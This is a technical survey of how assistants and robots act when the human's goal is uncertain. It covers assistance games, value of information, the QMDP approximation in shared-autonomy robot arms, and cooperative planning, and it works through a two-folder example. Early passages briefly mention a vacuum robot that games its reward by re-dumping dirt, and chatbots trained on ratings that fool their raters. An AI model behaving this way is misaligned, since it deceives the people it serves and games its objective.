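# Scalable approximations for acting under uncertainty about human goals

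## The assistant's problem: a hidden goal and the price of a question

Assistance under goal uncertainty is the problem of helping a person whose goal the assistant does not fully know. For example, someone may ask a household robot for a pie without naming the filling, or type a request with two sensible readings into a chatbot. The assistant can act on its best guess, ask, watch what the person does next, or wait. A wrong guess may be hard to undo, a question takes up the person's time, and watching or waiting delays the help. Researchers treat the choice as a decision problem with a definite best solution, and most of their difficulties come from trying to compute that solution.

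The mathematics has two main sources. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a helper that sees all of its user's actions but not the goal behind them, with desktop software and smart homes as intended uses. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses nearly the same structure to address a safety concern, that people state their objectives badly. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt gets the most reward by repeatedly dumping out the same dirt and cleaning it up again. A machine that treats its objective as something only the human knows has a reason to learn more before it commits to an action.

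### Two folders

The following problem can be solved by hand and contains most of what matters. A user wants an assistant to fetch a folder from the next room. The user wants the blue one with probability 0.6 and the red one with probability 0.4. Fetching a folder ends the task and gives a reward of +10 if it is the right one and −10 if it is the wrong one. Asking "blue or red?" gives a reward of −1 and gets a true answer. Waiting gives a reward of −0.1 and reveals nothing.

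Fetching the blue folder at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and fetching the red one is worth −2. Asking first is worth −1 + 10 = 9, because after the answer the assistant always brings the right folder, so it should ask. This choice is easy to work out without a theory, but the theory becomes useful when answers are unreliable, there are thousands of possible questions, and some steps can't be undone.

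### Known goals, hidden states and beliefs

The standard model of acting step by step toward a known goal is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give a racing game as an example: the state includes the track and the car's speed, the actions are steering and braking, and the reward is 1 at the finish and 0 before it. A discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards, so an earlier finish is worth more. The value of a state is the most that good choices can still earn from there, and it obeys the Bellman equation:

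V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], summed over s′

The best action has the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. If the assistant knew that the user wanted blue, it would fetch blue and receive a reward of 10.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) hides part of the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques for such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP adds to the MDP a set Ω of possible observations and a function O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′:

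POMDP = (S, A, T, R, Ω, O)

The agent no longer knows where it is, so it has to choose on the strength of everything it has seen so far. Fortunately it can compress that history into a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states, without losing anything it needs. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over s

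The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When the hidden thing is a goal θ that stays the same throughout, the sum drops out. The evidence about θ is what the human does or says, h, and the update becomes

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) P(h | s, θ)

The last factor is the human model, the assumed probability that a person with goal θ, in situation s, would do h. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses an update of this form for conversations.

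Suppose the user mumbles, so the assistant hears the right color only 80% of the time. If it hears "blue", the blue goal gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the red goal gets 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which rescale to probabilities of about 0.86 and 0.14. If it hears "red", the probability of blue drops from 0.6 to about 0.27.

### The assistance game

In an assistance game two players, a human and an assistant, act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the human can see. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the quantity that both players want to maximize as

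J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s, h, a; θ) ], summed over time steps t

with h the human's action and a the assistant's at each step. Because the reward is a shared one, the designer does not have to add a separate incentive to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, simply because both do better when the robot knows more. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with the usual training of chatbots on human ratings, where an answer that fools the rater scores as well as one that helps. In an assistance game the score depends on the true goal, and a fooled human adds nothing to it.

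Having two players makes the problem awkward because the best behavior of each depends on the other's. Both can be optimized at once by rewriting the game as one larger POMDP, but most working systems take the simpler approach of holding the human's behavior fixed. Rohin Shah and colleagues describe this approach in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Laidlaw and colleagues credit them with showing that the assistant's best response to fixed human behavior solves an ordinary single-agent POMDP, which Laidlaw and colleagues call an assistance POMDP.

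Shah explained the step in an interview on the TalkRL podcast. The unknown reward becomes an unobserved part of the state. The person's behavior, which depends on that reward, becomes part of how the state changes. Fern and colleagues describe the same problem as a set of MDPs with the same states, one for each goal. The assistant starts in one of them, chosen at random, and isn't told which.

This simplification makes the assistant's performance depend heavily on the human model. The solution of an assistance POMDP is optimal for the modeled person, who may differ from the actual user. Suppose the assistant assumes truthful answers, but this user's answers are right only 60% of the time. If the assistant asks, which lowers its reward by 1, and then fetches whatever the user names, its average reward is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 1. The expected reward under its model was 9, and it would have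 averaged 2 by not asking.

### Planning over beliefs

An assistance POMDP is also a Bayes-adaptive MDP, a decision problem with an unknown but fixed parameter in which the planner counts the belief as part of the state. That turns a problem with hidden information into one without any, since the assistant always knows its own belief. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the Bellman equation for the case where the reward is known and the workings of the world are not. For an assistant the reward is the unknown, so its average under the belief takes its place:

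V(s, b) = max over a of [ Σ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) + γ Σ P(o | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

The first sum runs over goals. The second runs over the assistant's possible next observations, each consisting of the new state s′ and the human's action. The belief after the Bayes update on that observation is b′. A policy that picks the maximizing action everywhere is Bayes-optimal.

The b′ inside the last V is the important part, because it makes an action's value include whatever better choices the new belief will allow. A question can therefore have the highest value of any action without a separate bonus for curiosity. In the folder example, with γ = 1, fetching blue gives 2. Asking gives −1 now and then certainty about the color, which is worth 10 whichever color it is, so the total is 9. Waiting gives −0.1 and leads back to the same belief, whose value is 9, so the total is 8.9. Waiting can never be right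 here, but the example includes it because a common approximation called QMDP will choose it anyway.

An assistant that knew the goal from the start would earn 10. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, notes that a Bayes-optimal policy generally earns less than one chosen with knowledge of the truth. In the folders example, the shortfall is exactly the penalty for asking the question.

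Assistants differ from the learners in most of this literature. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a Bayes-adaptive agent that updates its belief using both the rewards it receives and the states it visits. The assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues define chooses its actions using only past states and actions. It cannot try an action and see the reward, so it has to learn about the goal from the person.

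### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected gain in reward from being able to choose after an observation instead of before it:

value of information = E[ best value after the observation ] − best value before it

With the folders this is 10 − 2 = 8. The question costs 1, so asking beats guessing by 7, and it would still be worth asking at any price below 8. The figure depends on the belief. If the probability of blue is p, the best immediate fetch is worth |20p − 10|, and asking pays whenever p lies between 0.05 and 0.95. (Usage varies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the name to the expected reward once the answer is in, before subtracting what acting now would bring. On their definition the figure here is 10.)

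Uncertainty alone does not make a question valuable. If both folders hold copies of the same document and either will do, the assistant is still just as unsure which one the user has in mind, but the answer has no value. An answer can also change the assistant's belief and still have no value. Take the user whose answers are right 60% of the time, but suppose the assistant now knows this. Hearing "blue" raises the belief in blue from 0.6 to about 0.69, and hearing "red" lowers it to 0.5. Red does not become the better bet in either case, so a single answer has zero value. For this reason, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to choosing questions by expected information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty, because it does not account for the reward at stake in the task.

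A question can also be worth asking only because of the questions that may follow it, a point central to the account of clarification in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026). In the example of the mumbling user, asking one question and then fetching is worth 5. If the assistant may repeat the question, and each mumble is independent of the last, its best policy is to keep asking until it has heard one color two more times than the other, which is worth about 5.9. After a first "blue", the answer to a second question cannot make red the better folder to fetch. But hearing "red" would make a third question worthwhile, so asking again is worth 7.25, slightly more than the 7.14 for fetching immediately. An assistant that looks only one question ahead would leave out the value of that third question and fetch after the first "blue".

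### Why not learn the goal first?

The obvious alternative is to find out what the person wants first and then optimize it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function by watching someone act, is the classic method of this kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that the robot only watches. A person who makes coffee efficiently is not teaching anyone to make it, and a robot that only watches cannot ask questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

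Shah's argument on TalkRL applies to any system with separate learning and control modules, including one that asks questions. The learning module estimates the reward, possibly as a distribution over many rewards, and the control module then maximizes its expected value. An assistance system does both in a single plan. Shah's example of the benefit is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes it, asks Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then adds it. A system that must finish learning before it acts can't follow that plan. It has to guess the filling or wait until Alice is back to make the crust.

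The pie example also shows why such an assistant goes ahead with whatever serves every likely goal but delays an irreversible step that would rule some of them out. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) isolates this effect in a game where the agent can learn nothing about the reward until a set time, when it learns the reward exactly. The solution trades expected reward against the ability to do well later under a range of possible rewards. In the folder example, asking was better than guessing only because a wrong fetch could not be undone. Suppose instead that the user can hand back a wrong folder, and the assistant loses 2 for the mix-up but earns the usual 10 for fetching the other one. Guessing blue is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, slightly more than asking.

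The assistant must also choose which questions to ask. Shah imagines a household robot that asks when its owner eats dinner, what color the owner would paint the house, and where the owner would hide if aliens came from Mars. All the answers would improve its estimate of the reward function, but the robot can tell that the last question is a waste of time only if it knows which situations are likely to arise. In the two-module design, the planner has that knowledge but does not ask the questions. The combined system can postpone a question until the answer is likely to matter. More generally, *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* explains that optimal exploration reduces uncertainty only where doing so raises expected future return.

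The assistant can also learn from what people do while it is helping them. In another of Shah's examples, a robot loading the dishwasher notices its owner gathering ingredients for a pie, so it gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A robot using inverse reinforcement learning would usually watch the whole pie being made and help the next time. An assistant can learn from corrections in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the game Minecraft. When it made the walls too tall and the player broke one of the blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Under a sensible human model, a player who wanted tall walls would be unlikely to break that block, so the assistant could infer from one correction that the other blocks should go too.

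Keeping the two modules and alternating between them, with ten steps of learning, then ten of acting, and so on, fails because the modules still don't exchange information, so neither can plan around what the other will do. Shah says on TalkRL that people suggested this scheme so often that the 2020 paper included it to show why it fails. Reward learning is equivalent to an assistance problem with a communication phase followed by an action phase, and the two approaches can do equally well when every useful question is available at the start. In the folder task, for example, a robot that always asked about the color before moving would also earn 9, but it would still lose 1 by asking when both folders held the same document.

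These examples support assistance only when the problem is solved exactly, and an approximation may or may not keep the benefits. Shah acknowledges that the paper covers the mathematics and whether the optimal agent is the one people would want, but not how to build it.

### Why nobody solves it exactly

Beliefs are continuous, but with two folders the belief is a single number between 0 and 1, so a planner can work out the value for the whole range. A belief over a thousand possible goals takes 999 numbers, and no table can hold a value for every combination. The Minecraft task of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than 10^400 possible goals, so an assistant cannot list them or assign each one a probability.

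Even if a planner considers only the beliefs it can reach from its current one, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With ten actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 100 possible histories after one step and 10^20 after ten. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives this growth as the reason large Bayes-adaptive problems cannot be solved exactly.

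A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to get around this in general. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The result is surprising because the goal is the only hidden thing and it never changes. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even when the world itself is perfectly predictable, because the human is still unpredictable. For POMDPs in general, the same restriction makes the question easier (NP-complete, which is a lower level of difficulty under the usual assumptions).

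The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle is a formula that begins "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ …" and ends with a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause is a possible goal, and the user secretly holds one of them. The user and assistant take turns setting variables to 0 or 1, the user by coin flips, and the reward is 1 if the secret clause ends up true. The assistant can guarantee the reward only if it can satisfy every clause however the coins land, which means the formula must be true. Finding the assistant's best policy therefore solves the puzzle, and such puzzles are among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

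Fern and colleagues rightly call these constructed cases pathological, because the user's moves reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late, whereas real users reveal their goals constantly. In one of their tests, a desktop helper predicted which folder a user was heading for and offered shortcuts to it. Their general-purpose approximation compared favorably with a system that other researchers had built by hand for that task. Some versions of the problem even allow guarantees. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that human and assistant play repeatedly. The hardness result means that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can solve every assistance problem exactly, but methods can still do well on the problems people actually have.

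Practical methods simplify the Bellman equation over beliefs or avoid it altogether, which can easily remove the assistant's reason to ask about the human's goal. Three questions help determine whether a given method has done this.

Asking a question can be worthwhile only if the approximation lets later choices depend on the answer. If the assistant must fix its whole plan in advance, the best plan that includes a question is to ask and then fetch blue regardless. That earns −1 + 2 = 1, less than the 2 it would earn by fetching blue without asking.

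Approximations differ in whether the assistant must act to learn the goal or learns it without acting. If the calculation assumes that the goal will become known by itself after the next step, waiting appears to be worth −0.1 + 10 = 9.9. Asking is worth 9, so the assistant waits and never learns the goal.

Asking immediately reduces the assistant's reward by 1, while the +10 comes later, when the assistant fetches the folder. A training method that does not credit the question for that later reward will teach the assistant to stop asking.

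## A robot arm that plans as if the goal will soon be revealed

An assistant that plans as if the goal will become known after the next step will wait forever in the folder example, but the same assumption works well for some robots. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot, often with a joystick, while the robot adds its own movements. Steering a robot arm without this help is tedious because a joystick controls fewer directions than the arm can move in. The robot could do much of the work if it knew which object the person wanted.

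In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) model helping a user steer a robot arm as a POMDP in which only the user's goal is hidden. The possible goals are the objects on a table, and the user's joystick input is evidence of which one they want. Because the researchers cannot solve the POMDP exactly, they use QMDP, an approximation that scores each action as if the hidden state will be fully known after the next step.

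### One value function per goal

The human model assumes that people steer roughly efficiently. Each object has a cost function, which charges a constant amount per step while the hand is far from the object and less as it gets close. The probability of a sequence of inputs ξ falls exponentially with its total cost for the goal θ:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(−C(ξ; θ))

Pushing the joystick toward the cup is therefore likely if the person wants the cup, and the robot uses Bayes' rule to turn the person's inputs into a belief about the goal. Only those inputs count as evidence. If the robot also counted the arm's path, each movement it made toward the cup would strengthen its belief that the person wants the cup, which would cause more movement toward it.

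The robot then needs a value function for each goal. Let Q(s, a; θ) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally for a known goal θ from then on. QMDP averages these values over the belief:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) Q(s, a; θ), summed over goals

The robot takes the action with the highest average score across the possible goals. The calculation omits the updated belief b′ that appears in the Bellman equation over beliefs, so an action's score does not depend on what the robot would learn from taking it.

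In exchange, the calculation is fast. Javdani and colleagues simplified it further by assuming that the robot will finish without more input from the person, which let them write the value for each goal as a formula. They also penalized movements that depart from the person's command.

The method needs a list of goals in advance. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) drops this requirement by having a language model propose likely goals as the scene changes and write the code to help with each. The joystick input still determines how much weight each goal gets.

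### Helping before the goal is clear

Many earlier systems predicted the most likely goal and then helped the person reach it. Javdani and colleagues compared QMDP with a system of this kind, which blends the person's command with an automatic movement toward the predicted object. The automatic movement gets more weight as the system's confidence in its prediction rises, and that confidence is zero until the robot's hand comes within a set distance of an object.

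QMDP can help sooner because the same movement often makes progress toward several goals. Suppose the hand starts some distance back from two cups that are side by side. Moving forward brings it closer to both, so that movement has the best average value across the two goals even if they are equally likely. Once the hand is directly between the cups, moving toward one takes it away from the other, and the robot has no reason to prefer either until the person pushes one way.

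Ten people with experience in robotics used both systems to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with QMDP (p = 0.006) and gave less joystick input (p = 0.021), but they did not like it better. They rated whether they would like to use each system on a seven-point scale, giving blending an average of 4.9 and QMDP 4.1, and also leaned toward blending when they compared the two directly. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers had expected people to prefer the faster system. One participant disliked the feeling that the arm had a mind of its own. Some of those who preferred QMDP let the arm move mostly on its own and only corrected it, while those who preferred blending often steered against it.

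Later experiments covered feeding and gift wrapping. In the feeding task, people steered a fork toward one of several bites of food. A predict-then-act system, which helps only once it is confident of the goal, helped 31% of the time. The QMDP arm could turn the fork and bring it close to all the bites before identifying the one the person wanted. Users said this early help was the most useful, since it covered the slowest part of the task.

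In the gift-wrapping task, the person wrapped one box while the robot had to stamp a different one. If the person seemed to be reaching for either the green or the white box, the robot could start on another box without knowing which of those two the person wanted. Javdani (2017), in *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, reports that people reached their goals faster and with less input than with methods that predict a single goal. They also spent less time idle and collided with the robot less often.

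### Why it waits forever

In the two-folder example, the value of a fetch depends on the goal, so fetching blue averages only 2. Waiting and then fetching the right folder would earn 9.9 whichever color the user wants, and asking first would earn 9, so the assistant waits. Its belief in blue is still 0.6 afterward, so it repeats the calculation and waits again, losing 0.1 at every step.

If waiting is not an option, QMDP selects the question. That is the right choice, but the score ignores what the question would reveal about the goal. A question about the weather would also score 9 if it carried the same penalty, and it would score higher than the useful question if its penalty were slightly smaller. QMDP assumes that the assistant will know the goal after any action that delays the decision, so it selects the delaying action with the smallest penalty.

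This can also make the assistant ask too much. Suppose the assistant is helping the mumbling user, whose color it hears correctly 80% of the time, and again cannot wait. After it hears "red" twice in a row, fetching red is worth about 8.3 and asking a third time only about 7.8. QMDP scores the third question at 9, as though the answer were certain to be right, so the assistant asks again.

Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) formalize the objection in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*. They define an informative action as one that yields an observation but is never part of the best policy once the state is known. If the information adds more value than the action subtracts, a planner that never takes such actions loses at least the difference. For an assistant that always fetches blue immediately, the loss is the 7 by which asking beats guessing.

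They apply this to the tiger problem, a standard POMDP example. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of 0, and opening the other door gives 100. Listening gives a reward of −1 and reveals where the tiger is. Under their formula, listening is worth −1 + 100 = 99 and opening either door is worth 50 on average, so QMDP would listen, for the same bad reason that it asks about the folders when it cannot wait. Arora and colleagues conclude instead that QMDP will open a door at random, which does not follow from the formula.

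Their other example is sounder. A drone in the middle of a three-by-three grid is looking for a car in one of the eight surrounding cells, and it can make only a short flight. Reaching the car earns 100 points, climbing to see where the car is loses 2, and any other move loses 1. Climbing first earns 96 on average, while a drone using hindsight optimization, a close relative of QMDP, earns about 34. QMDP also fails to climb first, though by a narrow margin. It scores climbing at 96 and a first move in any direction at 96.5, because it assumes that the drone will learn the car's position either way and the move might reach the car immediately.

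Javdani and colleagues use "QMDP" and "hindsight optimization" as two names for one method, but Arora and colleagues distinguish them. QMDP assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after the next action, while hindsight optimization, in their account, assumes that the agent cannot change it. Both use the same formula to choose an action, but they give different estimates of the reward the agent can get. Hindsight optimization averages the best value for each possible goal, which gives 10 for the folders. QMDP averages each action's value across the goals and takes the highest average, which gives 9.9. Both overestimate the true value of 9, but QMDP is closer.

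In problems with random events, hindsight optimization usually also treats their outcomes as known in advance. This makes no difference for Javdani's arm, whose movements are deterministic in the model.

### When people reveal the goal anyway

Javdani and colleagues write that their system "never tries to gather information". They argue that it doesn't need to, because the person is always steering, which supplies information without the robot asking. They also expect that people would be frustrated if the robot treated them as an oracle to consult at will.

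The folder example gives a rough test of this defense. Suppose the user has a fixed chance of revealing the color at each step, perhaps by glancing at a blue label. Waiting is better than asking whenever that chance is above 10%. At 50%, an assistant that waits earns 9.8 on average. At 2%, it waits 50 steps on average and earns only 5. If the user is certain to reveal the goal at the next step, QMDP's assumption is true and its plan is exact, as it is in some assistance games.

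In *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, Aronson and Admoni strengthen the defense and also find where it fails. The robot needs to know which of two goals the person wants only if the goals call for different robot movements. In that case, an efficient person will usually steer differently for each goal, so the robot gets the information when it needs it.

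They proved a version of this for two goals and a person who chooses better actions exponentially more often. Let R_min be the loss from the second-best robot action, R_max the loss from the worst, and n the number of actions. Once R_min is large enough, the expected loss is at most

R_max / (1 + exp(R_min) / (n − 1))

If two of three actions are wrong and each wrong action has a cost of 5, the bound is about 0.07. If that cost is 10, the bound is below 0.001. Each mistake is worse, but the person is exponentially less likely to give the misleading input that would cause it.

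The proof assumes that the person can command any movement the robot can make. But many joysticks control only two directions at a time, and the person has to switch modes to use the others. Pushing the arm forward may then be the best available input for either cup, even though a robot that knew the goal would already be moving diagonally. The robot learns nothing about the goal from that input.

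Aronson and Admoni built a task with this property and tested it on 12 people, who steered a laboratory arm from home toward one of two cups. An eye tracker gave the robot evidence about the goal in addition to the joystick input. In 21 of the 47 trials that combined the two, gaze indicated a goal within the first 20 seconds. Those trials were shorter than the joystick-only trials, and people had to steer for less of the time. But gaze gave no prediction in 17 of the 47 trials, and overall the combined system was not significantly faster than the joystick alone. The benefit therefore appears only in trials that the researchers selected because the prediction came early. Trials in which the robot used only gaze as evidence were slower than both other kinds.

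The robot can also misinterpret accurate steering. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, searched thousands of simulated scenarios for failures of Javdani's system. As they expected, some failures involved very noisy steering. They were surprised that the arm also failed with a nearly perfect user when one bottle stood close behind another and the user wanted the back one. The arm stopped at the front bottle and stayed there while the user kept steering toward the other.

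The arm got stuck because the cost function drops near an object. As the hand approached the front bottle, the cost of that goal fell far below the cost of the other, so the robot's belief concentrated on the front bottle. The robot's movement toward it then canceled the user's command. Removing the drop in cost fixed the problem. Pushing the joystick all the way also freed the arm, so a real user could eventually reach the intended goal, but only by working against the robot's assistance.

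People can correct a robot's mistaken belief about their goal only if they notice it. If a tissue and a cup lie in the same direction, an efficient movement toward the tissue looks the same as one toward the cup, so the user cannot tell which one the robot has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes a robot that moves in a way that shows its belief.

*Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy* (2019) adds back the information gathering that QMDP leaves out. The robot weighs progress toward the goal against moving to places where the person's next input will reveal more about what that goal is. This lets it gather information without asking the person anything.

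*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) instead trains goal inference and assistance together. Its system had a 6.3% higher success rate than the previous best methods. Its analysis concludes that a robot should help less when it is less certain of the goal. This makes sense when the goals require conflicting actions, but in the feeding task, the most useful help came while the robot was still unsure which bite the person wanted.

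### When greed is safe

Fern and colleagues had used QMDP for assistants before Javdani's work on robot arms. They note that when the goal is very uncertain, it often leads the assistant to do nothing. Their remedy is a limited search through possible future observations, which applies QMDP only at the end of each branch. Later choices in the search depend on what the assistant will have observed. (If they depended on the sampled goal itself, the search would collapse to QMDP.)

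Fern and colleagues did not test asking questions, but they believed a small amount of look-ahead would be enough to handle it. In the folder example, however, each step of look-ahead lowers the score for waiting by only 0.1, so asking does not become the best choice until the search looks ten steps ahead. The computation grows exponentially with depth.

For one class of problems, called helper-action MDPs, Fern and colleagues could guarantee good results without look-ahead. In these problems, each user action has a matching helper action, such as opening the door that the user is about to go through. The assistant receives a reward of 1 each time the user accepts its help and 0 otherwise. The user always accepts help that suits the goal and can ignore other help without penalty.

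Finding the optimal policy is still PSPACE-complete, but a simple greedy rule does nearly as well. The assistant tracks the goals that fit everything the user has done, then offers the help that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities.

Each refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the offer suited at least half of it, the refusal rules out all of those goals. If the offer suited less than half, then so did whatever the user did instead, because the assistant had picked the most widely suitable action. Only goals that suit the user's action stay on the list, so again less than half remains. After n refusals, at most 2^(−n) of the initial probability is left, and the true goal is always part of it. The number of refusals therefore cannot exceed

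log₂(1 / P(θ))

The average of this quantity over goals is the entropy of the initial belief, a standard measure of uncertainty. The assistant's expected regret, the reward it loses on average compared with an assistant that knows the goal, is at most this entropy. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the user refuses at most ten offers, however long the task lasts. Fern and colleagues showed that for some problems, any assistant must lose at least half this limit on average.

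Acting greedily is safe here because a wrong offer forgoes only one reward and teaches the assistant a lot about the goal. By contrast, fetching the wrong folder ends the task with a reward 20 lower than fetching the right one, so the assistant learns of its mistake too late. In the version where the user can hand back a wrong folder, which is much closer to a helper-action problem, guessing was slightly better than asking.

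Fern and colleagues tested greedy assistants on 12 graduate students. In one game, the students walked through a grid of rooms to fetch wood, food or gold while the assistant opened doors for them. Two versions of the assistant cut the students' actions by 55% and 51%. Opening doors at random would have cut them by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut them by 78%. With simulated users, the deepest search increased the reduction from 54% to 62%, but it also increased the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. On the desktop task, also with simulated users, their assistant reduced the average number of clicks to reach a folder from 1.37 to 1.23.

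The second game was set in a kitchen, where the assistant helped prepare one of eight recipes and acted directly instead of only making offers. One version used QMDP with a fixed model of the user and tended to wait until it was nearly sure of the dish. It saved 54% of the students' actions. The other version estimated the value of each action as if the assistant would help only once and leave the rest to the user. It acted sooner and saved 64%, probably because it did not count the benefit of giving better-informed help later. The researchers did not let either version pour ingredients into the bowl, because pouring cannot be undone.

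## Planning with a human who acts in order to be understood

The assistants described so far assume that the user pursues a goal and reveals it only incidentally. But a user who knows that the assistant is unsure has a reason to make the goal obvious. Someone steering a robot arm toward the left of two cups might start by swinging wide to the left, even though the direct path is shorter. Researchers call this behavior pedagogic because the person chooses actions partly to inform the robot. A pragmatic robot interprets the person's actions as partly meant to teach it, while a literal robot assumes that the person acts as if no robot were watching.

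Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an office-supply problem to show that an expert can be a poor teacher. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot concludes that the person prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, at a loss of 0.02, a robot that understood this to mean the person values the two almost equally would have made 50 of each, worth 50.

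In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth as much as 51 of each item. An expert who ignores the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

### A coordinator that hands out rules

Finding such solutions is hard because the best signal depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the best interpretation depends on which signals the person would send. In general, problems with two decision-makers who have different information are NEXP-complete, which computer scientists believe makes them harder than any problem in PSPACE.

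Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get around this with an imaginary coordinator that sees everything both players see but does not know the goal. At each step, it tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible goal. The human takes the action listed for the true goal. Because the coordinator wrote the rule, it can work out from that action which goals remain possible. The coordinator is now the only decision-maker and the goal is the only hidden quantity, so the game becomes an ordinary POMDP. The method works because the goal is the only information the players don't share.

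Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, imagine a person who can press a blue or a red button to request an object. Suppose the user in the folder example has these buttons, and pressing one doesn't reduce the payoff. If the coordinator has the user press the button that matches the folder and the assistant fetch the folder in the button's color, they always earn 10. They also earn 10 if both follow the opposite convention. But if the user follows one convention and the assistant the other, they earn −10 every time. A coordinator can pick the convention for both, whereas a real user and assistant have to arrive at the same one. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on whichever option stands out, which here is surely the matching one.

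The coordinator also has a very large number of rules to consider. If the human has |A_H| actions, the robot has |A_R| and there are |Θ| goals, the coordinator has

|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

choices at each step. For example, suppose a person and a robot cook together, and each can prepare one of two ingredients or do nothing. With six possible recipes there are 3^6 = 729 rules for the human, and 2,187 choices once the robot's three actions are included.

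### Working out the human's best action

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to avoid searching through these rules. The planner works backward from the last step and builds conditional plans for the robot. A conditional plan σ consists of an action a to take now and a list v that gives the plan to follow after each possible human action. For each plan, the planner stores α_σ(s), the plan's value in state s, where s includes the goal.

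When the planner evaluates a plan, it already knows how the robot will respond to each human action and what that response is worth for each goal. It can therefore calculate the value of a human action h to someone who knows the goal:

Q_H(s, h, σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, h, a) α_v(h)(s′), summed over s′

The human can see the whole state, so a rational human will choose the action with the highest value. The value of the plan is then

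α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max over h of Q_H(s, h, σ)

The planner does this for every state and goal, discards plans that cannot be the best, and moves back one step. When it reaches the start, it selects the plan with the highest average value under the robot's belief.

Malik and colleagues proved that choosing the best human action for each goal separately gives the same answer as searching through all the rules, because once the robot's responses are fixed, the best action for one goal does not depend on what the human would do for another. With six recipes and three actions, the planner compares 18 values for each plan and arrangement of ingredients instead of 729 rules. For the plan "fetch the color of the button", it finds that a user who wants blue should press blue and a user who wants red should press red, without considering the rule "always press blue".

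The update can also handle people who make mistakes. The planner averages over the human's actions instead of taking the maximum. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(β Q_H), and a higher β describes a more reliable person.

In the cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the six-recipe game in 0.3 seconds. Adding ingredients made the game harder to solve with either method. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, and the new one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues also built the update into approximate solvers, and the largest game they solved had about 10^10 states. But the planner must still consider every goal separately, so it could not handle a task with as many possible goals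 as building in Minecraft.

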